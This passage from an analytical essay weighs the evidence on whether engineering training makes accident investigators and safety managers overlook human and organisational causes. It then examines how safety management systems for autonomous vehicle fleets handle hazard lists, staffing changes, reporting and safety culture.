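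A defender of the argument could reply that an analyst can list a human error without understanding it. The human column of the dialysis diagram, for example, includes the nurse taking a yellow signal to mean that everything was fine. An analyst who stops there has found a human error but missed the confusing signal pattern and the incomplete specification behind it. Svenson's manual warns of this with the example of an electrician who traces an incident to a human error and probably stops, whereas a human factors expert would go on to ask what led to the error.

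This reply may well be right, but the manual's electrician is an illustration, not a measured result. The reply also makes the argument hard to refute, because engineers would count as neglectful whether they listed few human errors or many. Researchers could settle the matter by counting how many steps each analyst took beyond the first human error.

The dialysis study is less informative about organisations because the AEB diagram has no column for them. An analyst can include the organisation as a barrier that failed, or discuss it afterwards as context. Svenson's own diagram of the accident has 19 places for a barrier. Most of the proposed barriers involve the machine, its alarms, or training and checks by staff, and only two mention management or the organisation.

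Analysts' professional background did seem to affect the remedies they proposed. The number of acceptable solutions was related to their training, their motivation or both, while their basic account of the accident depended less on either. A shared method may therefore help professions agree more on what happened without giving them the same ideas about prevention. But the study cannot separate the effect of training from that of motivation. Nor can it separate the effect of training from that of the traits that lead people to become engineers, since the participants had chosen their professions long before.

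### What accident investigators notice

Carl Rollenhagen and colleagues surveyed Swedish accident investigators in healthcare, transport, nuclear power and the rescue services. *The context and habits of accident investigation practices* (2010) reports the answers of 108 of them, who differed in how far they saw the "human factor" as a dominant cause of accidents. Reiman and Rollenhagen add that investigators in some industries, such as rail, tended to blame individual error, while those in others paid more attention to the conditions in which people worked.

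These differences correspond to the investigators' industries. Each industry recruits from certain professions but also has its own manuals, history and habits, and a one-time questionnaire cannot separate the effects of professional background from those of the industry itself. Most of the investigators also thought that upper management had a relatively strong influence on safety. If investigators who believe this still write reports about loose brackets and inattentive drivers, it is probably not because they are unaware that managers matter.

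Cedergren and Petersen (2011), in *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations*, examined 35 railway accident reports that the national investigation boards of three Scandinavian countries issued in 2008 and 2009. They coded all 1,576 sentences in the analysis sections that described a cause. Equipment, physical processes and the actions of front-line staff accounted for 68 to 78 per cent of them, depending on the country. Company management and organisation accounted for 19 to 27 per cent, and regulators and government for 3 to 5 per cent. A second person coded about a third of the reports, and their results agreed closely with the first coder's.

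Cedergren and Petersen also interviewed two representatives of each board. No board had more than four dedicated railway investigators, and most of the investigators had technical or operational backgrounds. None of the boards routinely brought in a specialist in human factors or psychology. The researchers concluded that investigators tend to concentrate on their own areas of expertise.

This evidence matches the training explanation most closely, but it has gaps. All three boards employed similar people and produced similar reports, so there was no board with differently trained investigators, such as sociologists, for comparison. Nobody knows what share of the causes in a report should be organisational, and investigators will naturally write a good deal about a broken wheel before they discuss the maintenance budget. The investigators' backgrounds also included driving trains, maintaining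 equipment and managing traffic. Many of them may have learned what to look for on the job, in which case the finding would reflect experience close to the machinery rather than engineering degrees.

Two of the boards consistently used a formal investigation method and the third used none, yet all three divided their attention between the levels in much the same way. Changing the method may therefore do less than reformers hope to counter the influence of investigators' degrees if the same people carry out the investigations.

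Few employers seemed to be looking for investigators with expertise in human behaviour. Dien, Dechy and Guillaume (2012), in *Accident investigation*, cite a 2001 European survey of 49 organisations, mostly public authorities and industrial companies. Only nine said that expertise in human behaviour and reliability would be a criterion for choosing an investigator.

### What happens to engineering students

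When a study follows the same people through their education, any change in their views cannot simply reflect who chose engineering. A comparison of professions cannot rule out that explanation. Cech (2010), in *Trained to Disengage?*, followed 245 students who entered engineering programmes in 2003 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the University of Massachusetts, Smith College and Olin College. They filled in a web survey each year for four years.

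Cech asked students to rate, from 1 to 5, how important various things were to a successful career. Between the first and third years, the average rating fell from 4.39 to 3.94 for understanding the consequences of technology and from 4.31 to 4.19 for professional and ethical responsibilities. Students also rated, from 1 to 4, how much various things mattered to their programmes. In the third year, the averages were 3.76 for foundations in mathematics and science, 2.95 for ethical and social issues, and 2.68 for the policy implications of engineering.

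Cech's later article, *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (2014), extended the analysis and again found that concern for public welfare declined. One of its four measures was the importance students gave to understanding how people use machines, which is close to human factors. The larger project surveyed more than 300 students and continued until 18 months after graduation, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Engineering Education May Leave Students Apathetic About Social Issues*. The concern did not return among those who took engineering jobs. *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* found little variation between the four colleges, despite their very different histories and missions.

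Cech argues that the programmes caused the decline, because students' views were related to how much they thought their programme emphasised ethics, policy and a broad education. The analysis allowed for differences between colleges and between men and women. This is better evidence that training has an effect than anything from the accident studies, but it is not conclusive. The survey covered only engineering students, and students in other subjects, such as history, might also become less idealistic between 18 and 22. Students rated their own programmes, so those losing interest in ethics might also have stopped noticing when a lecturer raised it. Later research on other engineering students found steady levels of social consciousness over four years, so the decline may not be general.

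These survey answers are also only indirect evidence of how graduates would carry out a safety review. Even after the fall, the average student still rated the consequences of technology as important. A graduate who cares a great deal about the public may not think to ask about the night crew, and one who cares very little may ask because the form requires it. Cech's results support the idea that an engineering education can change what students value, but they don't show that it changes which causes an engineer notices.

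### Human factors inside vehicle companies

For *Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* (2023), Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten people from Swedish automotive companies, including Volvo, Autoliv, Veoneer and Zenuity. Five were human factors experts, four were engineers working on automated vehicles, and one did both jobs. The interviews lasted 60 to 80 minutes. The interviewees kept bringing up agile development, in which small teams decide for themselves how to work and deliver software in short cycles, although the researchers had not planned to ask much about it.

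Most of them said that human factors knowledge went mainly into the vehicle's interface (its screens, sounds and controls). Human factors experts rarely or never had direct contact with the developers of the driving software, and one expert could reach the developers only through their group leader. One company had tried putting an interface specialist in every team, but it did not have enough specialists to continue. Studies with test drivers took too long for the short development cycles, and human factors tests, unlike ordinary software tests, were not formal enough for a computer to run automatically.

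Some requirements were also difficult to write down. One expert gave the example of a requirement that the vehicle should never surprise other road users. Developers would need to know which movements surprise people, in what traffic, and how to test for it. A safety engineer was not sure what counted as a human factors requirement and said that a framework was missing.

These accounts give some support to the training explanation. The interviewees said that engineers generally lack specialist knowledge of human factors, and some thought that developers' mindset would have to change. But they also described a shortage of experts, a lack of time and no agreed method, and even an engineer who understood human factors well would face these problems. The engineer who wanted a framework had noticed the gap but had no way to close it. In addition, half of the interviewees were human factors experts,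 who might be expected to think that companies need more human factors expertise.

The companion study *Requirements Strategy for Managing Human Factors in Automated Vehicle Development* (Muhammad, Knauss and colleagues, 2024) drew on 13 interviews across the global car industry. It reports that companies usually include human factors experts when they design an interface, but leave lane keeping, lane changes and collision avoidance to teams without them. These functions also affect people. Passengers are alarmed when a vehicle brakes hard for no visible reason, and uneasy when it drifts towards an oncoming truck, even if the gap is safe.

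The researchers asked the 13 interviewees whether several standard remedies helped, such as giving a named person responsibility for human factors requirements and placing human factors expertise in key roles. Some supported these measures, while others suggested they might not work as well as expected. All 13 had human factors knowledge, so even people who want the subject taken seriously disagree about how a company should organise it.

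Both studies cover the vehicle's design and its effects on the people who use or encounter it. They leave out the organisation that keeps it running, so an interviewee who worried about the vehicle surprising cyclists might never have considered how many technicians should work at night.

### Other reasons for the same neglect

Dien and colleagues partly blame training. They cite the French researcher Michel Llory, who described an "epistemological barrier" that makes it hard for some people, particularly engineers, to think about the organisational side of accidents. But they attach more weight to the analyst's position, because analysts often stop at causes they can propose a remedy for. The head of the shuttle company's workshop can order stronger brackets but cannot reverse a budget decision, so an investigation run from the workshop will tend to stop at the brackets, even if a psychologist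 holds that job.

They illustrate this with an explosion at a gas plant in Longford, Australia. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins found that the plant's owner and the courts had identified different causes, and his own investigation identified a third set. An owner facing legal claims and a court assigning liability need an explanation for different purposes, regardless of what their staff studied.

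Besides training, there are at least five explanations for why an inspector might leave the shuttle company's night crew out of a report. Each leads to at least one prediction that differs from what the training explanation would lead us to expect.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would favour it over training |
|---|---|---|
| Limited legal powers | Inspectors notice the short-staffed workshop but cannot order a change | Their private notes mention staffing and their orders do not, until the law changes |
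| Small budgets | Inspectors skip slow work, such as interviews, on every subject | The same inspectors find more organisational causes when they have more time |
| Industry resistance | Inspectors avoid findings that embarrass managers or cost a lot to fix | They raise cheap organisational problems and leave out expensive ones |
| Dependence on industry for information | Inspectors miss whatever companies do not record or hand over | Inspectors of every background miss the same things, and find them once they can read rosters and messages |
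| Difficulty of enforcing what nobody can measure | Inspectors pursue excessive working hours but not unanswered warnings | Inspectors with a background in psychology or law make the same choice |

The Scandinavian rail reports offer a rough check on some of these explanations. The investigation boards are independent and aim to prevent another accident without assigning blame. Because they do not have to win a case against a railway company, weak enforcement powers cannot easily explain why they wrote so much about equipment and front-line staff. Regulators do have to enforce their findings, so weak powers may influence their focus in addition to whatever influenced the boards.

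Budgets are a more plausible explanation, since all the board representatives complained of a shortage of resources, and the investigators in the Swedish questionnaire also considered staffing rather scarce. But a board that wrote much longer reports gave only a somewhat larger share of them to company management. Its reports averaged 44 pages, with a median of 78 passages about causes, while another board's averaged 13 pages, with a median of six. The share about company management was 24 per cent in the long reports and 19 per cent in the short ones. Length is, however, only a rough guide to the time and money behind a report.

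The evidence on industry resistance is thin and mixed. A majority of the 108 Swedish investigators thought they were free from pressure to follow a particular direction. But people may not notice pressure they have grown used to, or may not want to admit it on a form. Dien and colleagues describe taboo subjects that people inside an organisation avoid because discussing them would damage its morale and self-image, and this can happen without anyone making a threat.

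Even a sympathetic investigator can struggle to get information. Staff who fear blame keep quiet about how they really do a job, so an investigator may learn only the official procedure. Dien and colleagues argue that good organisational analysis takes long interviews, trust and more resources than companies usually give to an incident. If technicians refuse to talk to a sociologist, the sociologist will miss their view of their supervisor, just as an engineer who reads only the maintenance log would.

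Difficulty of measurement is the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from training, because both can produce the same behaviour. Dien and colleagues cite research finding that safety inspectors tend to report a problem only when they think they have a good chance of winning a case over it, whatever its effect on the hazard. An inspector might therefore report a cracked bracket rather than a poor safety culture because a tribunal will accept a photograph of the bracket. An inspector who had learned as a student to trust only what can be measured would make the same choice. Observing engineers alone cannot show which explanation is correct. A regulator would have to put people from other professions in the same post, under the same law, and see which problems they pursue.

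### Testing the explanations against each other

An agency could run such a test without waiting for an accident. It could give inspectors from several professions the same case file, based on something like the shuttle collision. Each inspector would first privately list everything that seemed dangerous and any further documents they wanted, then write the formal order they would actually issue. If engineers requested the workshop rosters less often than other inspectors, that would suggest that professional background influenced what they looked for. If inspectors of every profession listed the staffing cut privately but left it out of their orders, the agency should examine its legal powers, standards of evidence and relations with the industry.

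This would still not separate the effect of training from the effect of the kind of person who chooses engineering. To do that, the agency could send a randomly chosen half of its engineers on a serious course in human and organisational factors, then compare the two halves on a new case some months later. If the trained half did better, that would show that teaching can change what engineers notice, but not that their original degree had caused the problem. A regulator deciding whether to pay for the course mostly needs to know whether the teaching works.

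Something similar has happened outside an experiment. According to Dien and colleagues, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates accidents at chemical plants, had completed dozens of investigations before it produced its first thorough organisational analysis, after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery. They attribute the change partly to the 2003 report on the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, which traced the causes back through NASA's history to budget cuts by the White House and Congress. If they are right, one good example helped change an agency's practice within a few years, much faster than universities could have trained a new generation of engineers. New staff or outside advisers might also explain the change, but a regulator can hire those too.

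### When managers ignore the engineers

Other critics worry that technical experts have too little influence. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers at the maker of its booster rockets advised against launching in the cold because they feared that rubber seals in the boosters would fail, but managers overruled them. After the Texas City refinery explosion, the Chemical Safety Board found that BP had confused occupational safety (preventing injuries from accidents such as falls) with process safety (preventing explosions and leaks). A manager who better understood how a refinery can explode would have been less likely to make that mistake. On this view, putting more psychologists and fewer engineers in charge could make safety worse.

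The two complaints do conflict over some practical decisions. A regulator with money for one new inspector has to choose between a software engineer and a human factors specialist. A company has to decide whose objection can stop a launch or take a fleet off the road. Cedergren and Petersen want investigation boards to hire a wider range of specialists, but insist that some investigators must still know the industry in depth.

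The complaints have much in common about the causes of accidents, though. The shuttle company's technician knew about the loose brackets, but the warning went to a supervisor who could not act on it. Someone who thinks companies ignore technical experts would object to this, and so would someone who thinks companies ignore organisational factors. Whether a warning reaches a person with the authority to act is an organisational matter, even when the warning is about a technical fault.

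The standard of evidence that critics associate with engineering also counted against the *Challenger* engineers' warning. The seals had a long history of damage, but the data linking it to cold weather were incomplete, and the engineers could not put a firm number on the danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose study of the launch decision Dien and colleagues use, called such information a weak signal because it was so informal or ambiguous that the threat remained unclear. Judging how the seals might behave in the cold required engineering expertise. Someone also had to recognise that the engineers were being asked to prove the danger when they could offer only good reasons for concern, and engineering degrees do not usually teach that skill.

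So the missing knowledge may have to come from several professions working together. Svenson and colleagues recommended that experts with different training analyse accidents together, because otherwise they would not properly cover the interactions between people and machines. At the shuttle company, an engineer could say how soon a loose bracket becomes dangerous, and a human factors specialist could find out why the technicians had stopped reporting loose brackets. Neither could do much about these problems unless the company gave someone who listened to both the authority to keep a shuttle in the depot.

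## Effects on the design and running of safety management systems

The people who set up a safety management system (SMS) decide what goes on the hazard list, what the company measures and who receives reports. Later staff inherit these decisions as forms and procedures, and few will question what the forms leave out. If the system's designers thought of accidents mainly as equipment failures, the company can overlook human and organisational causes at every stage, from the first hazard list to the last investigation.

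### Listing hazards

A company often begins its hazard list by going through the vehicle's parts. At the shuttle company, engineers would ask how each part of the sensors, computer, brakes and steering could fail, and record each failure's likelihood, severity and remedy. This method works well for faults such as a loose bracket, but it will not identify a supervisor's lack of authority to withdraw a shuttle, because it only covers failures of vehicle parts.

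Engineering training is only one possible reason for this gap. Wichner and colleagues point out that autonomous vehicle companies combine car manufacturing, AI software and transport services, and that specialists in one of these may know little about safety in the others. A car safety engineer who has never worked in a depot may overlook night rosters, just as a depot manager might overlook machine learning errors.

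One proposed remedy is to have front-line staff check whether a risk assessment is complete, because they know how the work differs from the written procedure. Inviting them to a meeting where managers talk about safety does not count as such a check. In an hour's discussion, the night technicians would probably have added both the loose brackets and the supervisor's lack of authority to the list of risks.

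Another, more general reason to ask several people is that what someone sees as a risk may depend on their position in the organisation, as Dekker and Pitzer (2015) argue in *Examining the asymptote in safety progress*, a literature review on why safety improvements stall. If they are right, a list of risks from a single office will have gaps however able its staff are, even if they are all psychologists.

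People do appear on engineers' hazard lists, but sometimes only as a safeguard with a fixed success rate.

### A hazard entry and a change of shift

Suppose one line on the shuttle company's list reads "ADS does not respond to an obstacle". From test data, the engineers estimate that the ADS needs rescue once per 1,000 km. They credit the safety driver with catching 99 per cent of these cases, so the driver misses one in 100:

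1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

That is one miss per 100,000 km. The safety committee accepts the figure and closes the entry.

A few months later the operations office lengthens the drivers' shifts. The drivers are more tired and now catch only 90 per cent of cases:

1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

The driver now misses one case per 10,000 km, ten times as many as before, with the same vehicle, software and route.

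A purely technical log would not record the change. It contains distances, software versions, sensor faults and the moments when a driver took over. When the driver misses a case, the log usually shows nothing, because the ADS did not detect the danger and the driver did not act. Over a million kilometres, the ADS needs the driver to intervene 1,000 times. The log would show 990 takeovers on the old shifts and 900 on the new ones. An engineer who treats takeovers as a sign of trouble would conclude that the ADS had become about 9 per cent more reliable.

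The company would not quickly learn from collisions that this impression is wrong. Most misses end harmlessly, for instance because the obstacle moves. If one miss in 50 leads to a collision and the fleet drives 1,000 km a day, the company should now expect a collision about every 500 days instead of every 5,000. There is still about a 70 per cent chance that the first six months on the longer shifts will pass without one. The evidence of the change is in the roster, which another department keeps.

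A fixed success rate can also mislead the company when the software improves. Suppose a new version needs the driver to intervene only once per 2,000 km. With the driver still at 99 per cent, the entry would show one miss per 200,000 km, half the original rate. But drivers who rarely see a failure tend to watch less closely. If they now catch 97 per cent, they miss about one per 67,000 km, which is worse than before the update. The update reduces misses only if drivers catch more than 98 per cent of failures, so an engineer can't assess it without knowing how closely drivers will watch.

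These figures are invented, and a real change of shift might have a much smaller effect. The 99 per cent figure depends on conditions such as shift length, breaks and how recently the driver last saw the ADS fail, so it should not be treated as a property of the driver. A better entry would list those conditions, name a manager who must reopen the entry if one of them changes, and explain how the company checks the figure. Staff could, for example, replay a sample of recordings and look for cases where the driver should have intervened but did not. A fatigue specialist could help set the limits, but engineers already apply the same reasoning to brake pads that work only up to a certain temperature.

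Some guidance already treats drivers' performance as variable. *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing of Prototype Automated Driving System (ADS)-Operated Vehicles*, published by SAE, an engineering body that writes many vehicle standards, recommends pairing novice testers with experienced ones so that the novices learn how to react in various situations. A company that followed this advice would at least have noticed that its drivers differ, which is a first step towards asking what makes the same driver perform better or worse.

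### Changes in staffing and organisation

The longer shifts should have gone through management of change. SAE recommends that testers adjust the driving software during a road test only after a qualified person, such as a development engineer or safety engineer, has found the risk acceptable. This rule covers changes to software, so a company can follow it and still lengthen shifts without assessing the risk. Uber made another staffing change before its fatal crash in 2018, when it went from two people in each test car to one.

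The wording of published guidance may not settle whether a change such as a smaller night crew in the workshop needs an assessment. The *Information Report for Change Risk Management*, from an industry group called the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023), sets out a process for company-run fleets that do not rely on human drivers. The process addresses risks from planned and unplanned changes in a vehicle's "design and/or operation". A manager could reasonably read "operation" to include the smaller crew, but the managers who most need the procedure are the least likely to read it that way.

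Even proposals for a broader safety management system can leave it unclear whether organisational changes need a safety assessment. The framework that Wichner and colleagues propose lists changes to regulations, products or services, and goals and objectives as examples of changes that could affect safety. These are only examples, and the framework covers organisational design separately, under planning, but someone checking whether to assess a staffing cut would not find it listed. Adding a sentence to say that reorganisations, staffing cuts and new shift patterns count as changes would solve most of the problem.

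The omission probably matters more for autonomous vehicles than for airlines. Wichner and colleagues note that aviation's SMS depends on thousands of other regulations, on subjects such as training, records, spare parts and the control of operations. If an airline's SMS neglects one of these subjects, a separate rule may still apply. An autonomous vehicle company that copies the airline's SMS does not get those rules with it. Large airlines also use their trade association's audit standard, which adds to the basic model in areas such as contractors and management of change.

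### Choosing what to measure

Vehicles produce a great deal of data about themselves, which makes some safety indicators much cheaper than others.

In October 2026 the European Commission presented work on safety performance indicators to the UN group developing the new rules on automated driving. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, the indicators include outcomes, such as crashes and injuries, and precursors, such as near misses and risky behaviour. Researchers tested two kinds of measure, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time before two vehicles would collide if neither changed course, on a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance measure would rank a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time (a score of 0.883), and the time measure about 83 per cent of the time (0.832).

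A regulator should want such indicators, but they describe only how vehicles move. A shuttle keeps the same distance from the car in front whether its safety driver is alert or nearly asleep, so the indicator would look normal until the driver had to intervene. To learn about its organisation, the shuttle company could measure how often the same defect returns after a repair, how many hours drivers actually work, and how long a technician waits for an answer to a warning. These measures do not require a theory of safety culture, and the company probably already has most of the data in its maintenance records, payroll and email.

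A low count of reported incidents can mean either few incidents or few reports, so it is a risky measure of safety. Dekker and Pitzer cite a study of Finnish construction and manufacturing from 1977 to 1991 that found a strong negative correlation (−0.82) between reported incidents and deaths. They also cite research that found passengers face a higher risk of death on airlines that report fewer incidents. Poorly run companies might have both more accidents and worse records, so neither finding shows that underreporting causes deaths. Still, a manager who earns a bonus for a falling incident count has a reason to discourage reports, regardless of what the manager studied.

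### Investigations that end at retraining

After the shuttle collision, the easiest corrective action to record is sending the driver on a course about watching the road. The course costs little, takes a day and produces a certificate, so the safety manager can close the case.

Dekker and Pitzer describe organisations that gather vast numbers of incident reports, leave many open, and analyse too few. The actions that follow tend to be controls on behaviour, re-education and new policies, which do not change the conditions of work. A company could check its response by imagining another driver, fresh from the course, at the end of the same long shift with the same amber light. If that driver would probably also have missed the trailer, the company has not fixed the problem.

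Engineering training may explain only part of this habit. Dekker and Pitzer trace some of it to Frederick Taylor's management movement of the early twentieth century, which separated the people who design the work from those who follow instructions. Taylor was an engineer, which supports the idea of an engineering bias. But Dekker and Pitzer also credit the experts who, around the middle of the century, stopped blaming careless workers and devised technology to prevent harm whatever an individual did. That approach is typical of engineering, and it would lead the shuttle company to redesign the warning light. A decision to run a retraining course may owe more to a manager's wish for a cheap, quick answer than to engineering training.

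### Reporting channels that staff do not trust

Much of what a company needs to know about fatigue, short cuts and ignored warnings can only come from its staff, and this reporting can fail badly. In *Illusions of safety*, Hunter (2015), then head of flight safety at the British Airline Pilots Association, wrote that airlines may discourage reports of fatigue by putting the pilots who file them through something close to a disciplinary procedure. Hunter estimated that at least one pilot in the UK probably falls asleep involuntarily on the flight deck every day, yet there had been only two formal reports of this in 30 years.

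One such episode a day would add up to nearly 11,000 over 30 years. Hunter did not say how the estimate was made, and a pilots' union has an interest in stricter limits on working hours. Even if the true number were a hundred times smaller, pilots would have formally reported only about one episode in 55. An airline whose safety management system relied on those reports would have concluded that its crews were well rested.

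Rule-makers know about the problem. GlobalAutoRegs lists a European Commission comment from December 2021 on a provision stating that occurrence reports are for preventing accidents, not assigning blame. The comment appears under the heading "just culture", which broadly means that staff can report honest mistakes without punishment. The shuttle company could easily copy that provision into its manual, but technicians will judge it by what happened the last time someone reported something. At this company the last report led to no action, which was discouraging.

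Organising the safety management system more neatly will not fix this either. Wichner and colleagues criticise the vehicle industry's guidance for placing the reporting system under safety policy, when its main purpose is to find hazards, which belongs to risk management. They accept that this placement is unlikely to make any company leave out a reporting system. Getting a reply mattered far more to the technician who emailed about the brackets than where the guidance placed the reporting system.

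### Safety culture as an outcome

Wichner and colleagues found that the clearest gap was in the treatment of safety culture. The lead author works at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and two of the four authors sit on the SAE committee for automated driving. The team collected about 1,700 elements from the tables of contents of safety management frameworks in industries including aviation, shipping, nuclear power, chemicals, pipelines and rail. They treated repetition as a sign of importance and variation as a sign of unclear terms.

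Most of the frameworks had no systematic structure for managing safety culture. The FAA's rule, for example, never mentions it. The vehicle industry's own document, AVSC's 2021 report on adapting an SMS, is for companies testing automated vehicles and borrows its approach from other industries. According to Wichner and colleagues, it follows the four components familiar from aviation and mentions safety culture only in short descriptive phrases, as an outcome rather than something to manage. The nuclear and chemical industries, by contrast, have described in detail what a healthy safety culture involves.

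If managers treat culture as an outcome, they run the rest of the SMS and expect good habits to follow, and nobody has the job of checking whether they do. Wichner and colleagues instead propose a cycle in which managers set out the behaviour they expect, help people to adopt it, monitor whether they have, and correct whatever gets in the way. They suggest monitoring through surveys, audits and workplace visits by leaders. Under this cycle, someone at the shuttle company would have asked the technicians whether reporting a fault was worth the trouble.

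Waiting for an SMS to create the safety culture it depends on is also risky. Fleming told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that an SMS needs the support of a mature safety culture and that its effectiveness depends on how mature that culture is. On this view, two companies could adopt the same manual and get very different results, with the SMS helping the company with the weaker culture less, even though that company needs it more.

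A comparison of tables of contents can show which topics the frameworks name, but not what companies do. The comparison also came from a team that was helping to design an alternative framework, so the team had some interest in finding gaps. The team admits that its proposal does not yet describe a healthy safety culture or explain how a company would know its system is good enough. A company could easily respond to a requirement to "manage culture" with only an annual survey and some posters.

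Later documents give safety culture more space. The SAE committee planned a recommended practice with safety culture management as its first element, followed by planning, governance, risk management and the vehicle's life cycle. UL 4600, a standard for the safety case of an autonomous vehicle, includes an approach for identifying the role of safety culture and managing the risks it creates. *Maintaining a Healthy Safety Culture in Autonomous Vehicle Development and Operations* (2026) explores how a company could use UL 4600 and safety performance indicators to build a just culture. BSI's *Road vehicles*, which gives guidance on demonstrating the safety of an ADS, covers activities after deployment as well as design and testing.

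The UN work also deals with people. In draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the approval authority checks that the manufacturer's safety policy describes how it will engage staff "in the culture of safety". Other guidance concerns the qualifications and experience of people whose decisions affect safety. Both are better than no guidance, although a manufacturer might well argue that experienced engineers alone meet the competence requirement.

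### Whether safety management systems reduce accidents

These weaknesses would matter less if companies with an SMS clearly had fewer accidents. *A Systematic Review of the Effectiveness of Safety Management Systems* (Thomas, 2012), written for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, is the most careful attempt to find out whether they do. Thomas searched seven databases and found 2,009 articles, of which 37 met the criteria. Only 14 of these concerned systems meant to prevent rare catastrophes, and the other 23 dealt with injuries at work. Three studies were about aviation, two about shipping and none about rail.

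The evidence was mostly weak. Only one study was a randomised controlled trial, the design that best isolates the effect of a measure from other influences, and it did not measure safety outcomes. Eighteen studies relied entirely on what people said about their own workplaces. A cheerful employee may rate both the managers and the safety record highly, which makes good management and safety look connected even if they are not.

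The remaining 19 studies used objective measures, and 15 of them dealt with injuries at work. Most of those 15 found benefits. Two found significantly lower accident rates in companies with a certified SMS, but companies that seek certification may have been better run to begin with. The studies differed on which parts of an SMS help. One study of the construction industry identified investigations, audits, subcontractor management and safety incentives as helpful, while a study of American manufacturers identified finding hazards, tracking the controls and promoting health.

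Only four objective studies looked at rare catastrophes, and their results were inconsistent. One, from the UK offshore oil and gas industry, linked management commitment and health promotion to lower accident rates. An American study found no real relationship between everyday safety performance and major accidents, which suggests that companies should not judge their risk of disaster by counting minor injuries. In a European study, scores from a standard SMS audit tool did not predict either injuries or leaks of dangerous substances.

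The audit result matters because the new UN rules require manufacturers to have audited safety management systems that cover the whole life cycle of an ADS (UN News, 2026). The result comes from one tool in a study published in 1996, so it does not show that audits in general are useless. But an authority that plans to rely on audit scores should first check that its own scores predict safety outcomes.

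Thomas states in the summary that an SMS "does appear to reduce accidents", but concludes in the discussion that even the latest research cannot adequately answer the question. The first statement is reasonable for injuries at work and the second for catastrophes. Thomas also excluded qualitative studies, so detailed accounts of how a particular organisation ran its SMS did not count as evidence. This is normal for a review of this type, but it removes much of the research on organisational causes.

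Accident trends seem to offer a simpler answer. Wichner and colleagues collected several from industries that use some kind of SMS.

| Industry | Measure | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines worldwide | Accidents | 44% fewer in 2015–2023 than in 2005–2014 |
| US aviation | Accidents per 100,000 flight hours | Down 10% between 2015 and 2021 |
| US chemical companies | Unplanned releases, fires and explosions | 282 in 2011, 189 in 2022 |
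| US workplaces | Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers | 3.5 in 2011, 3.7 in 2022 |
| US public transit | Reportable events per 100 million vehicle miles | 389 in 2012, 512 in 2021 |

The airline figure is the most impressive, but it compares totals for nine years with totals for ten, and the later period includes the collapse in air travel during the pandemic. Airlines also did not all adopt an SMS in 2015. Australia, for example, had required its scheduled passenger airlines to have one since 2009. Aircraft, navigation and training changed over the same years, and nobody can tell from the total which of these changes prevented an accident.

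The bad trends are just as hard to interpret. Wichner and colleagues suspect that transit agencies struggled because some had to satisfy two federal regulators with different SMS requirements. That may be true, but the agencies may also have become better at reporting, as they should if an SMS is working. Boeing committed to an SMS in 2019 and later had serious quality problems. Wichner and colleagues reply that this does not necessarily show that SMS principles failed, and ask whether earlier regulation would have helped. But accident trends can't count as evidence against an SMS if its supporters credit it when accidents fall and blame poor implementation when they rise.

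Rare accidents also make it hard to judge safety decisions by the accident record. Hunter estimated that a small UK airline might go about 80 years without a fatal accident, so a chief executive could halve the safety budget and not see the resulting accident for decades. Suppose the cut doubles the risk, to one fatal accident in 40 years. If accidents happen at random, the airline's chance of going ten years without one falls only from 88 per cent to 78 per cent, so its board could learn almost nothing from ten accident-free years about whether the cut was safe.

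Autonomous vehicles should be somewhat easier to study, because minor collisions are far more common than airliner crashes and large fleets cover long distances quickly. Researchers would still need companies that differ in how they run an SMS but are otherwise alike. In *SMS Under the Microscope*, a commentary on Thomas's review for the Flight Safety Foundation, Darby (2013) doubts that many flight departments would agree to use an SMS in only half of their operations for an experiment. Darby also suggests that some of the benefit could come from the extra attention any new programme brings, or from committed managers who would have improved safety without an SMS.

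### Paperwork in place of safety

Some critics think an SMS can make matters worse. Dekker and Pitzer argue that completing the paperwork can become a substitute for assessing risk, and that the systems meant to reveal a danger can then conceal it. They use the term "fantasy documents" for papers that describe a complicated, changing operation as if it were stable and under control. Audits, safety cases and probability calculations can all be fantasy documents. The shuttle company's hazard entry fits the description after the change of shifts, because its precise, committee-approved number is wrong by a factor of ten.

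Their main industrial example is BP, which warned in 2008 that it had "too many risk processes" and that these had become too cumbersome to manage effectively. Two years later the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and killed 11 people, after six years of supposedly incident-free work. The sequence shows that a company can have extensive formal risk management and still have a disaster, and that its own staff can recognise the problem beforehand, but it does not prove that the paperwork caused the blowout.

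Dekker and Pitzer also cite research that ranked safety measures by effectiveness. Written policies, record-keeping, incident investigations and emergency planning ranked low, while support from senior managers, careful choice of subcontractors and employee involvement ranked high. These rankings support critics of paperwork, but Thomas's review includes the construction study in which investigations and audits were associated with fewer accidents, so the research does not yet justify dropping any particular document.

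Hunter attributed empty paperwork to the motives of company directors, not to engineers. An airline's directors are unlikely to die in one of its aircraft, so the main risk to them is blame for someone else's death. They may end up with what Hunter called a "blame management system", perhaps bought from a consultancy that advertises protection for the board. Because so much depends on the operator's intentions, Hunter thought that an SMS might make safe operators safer and others less safe. The remedy on this view is firmer external rules, and Hunter's precedent is the load line on merchant ships. British shipowners decided how heavily to load their ships until, after many deaths and a long campaign, Parliament had an independent body set the limit.

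The usual reply is that a competent company already does what a working SMS documents. Wichner and colleagues quote Robert Sumwalt, a former chair of the US National Transportation Safety Board, who said "Just forget SMS", arguing that a professionally run aviation company should already be doing everything a full SMS contains. They extend this argument to any business where safety matters.

Thomas's review contains a similar defence, by analogy with parachutes. Nobody has run a randomised trial in which half the jumpers go without a parachute, because the need for one is obvious. Similarly, a company that wants to prevent a second accident has to find out what caused the first, and needs no experiment to justify doing so. Darby concludes that a safety management system may codify lessons from experience.

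The parachute analogy works better for safety activities than for documents. It clearly makes sense for the shuttle company to find out why a bracket came loose, but it is not obvious that a twelve-page form helps anyone to do it. A parachutist also learns within seconds whether the parachute has opened, whereas a company can run a useless SMS for years before an accident exposes it. Sumwalt's reply is most persuasive about companies that are already competent, because a badly run company can buy the same manual, fill in the same forms and appoint a safety manager with the same title without becoming safer.

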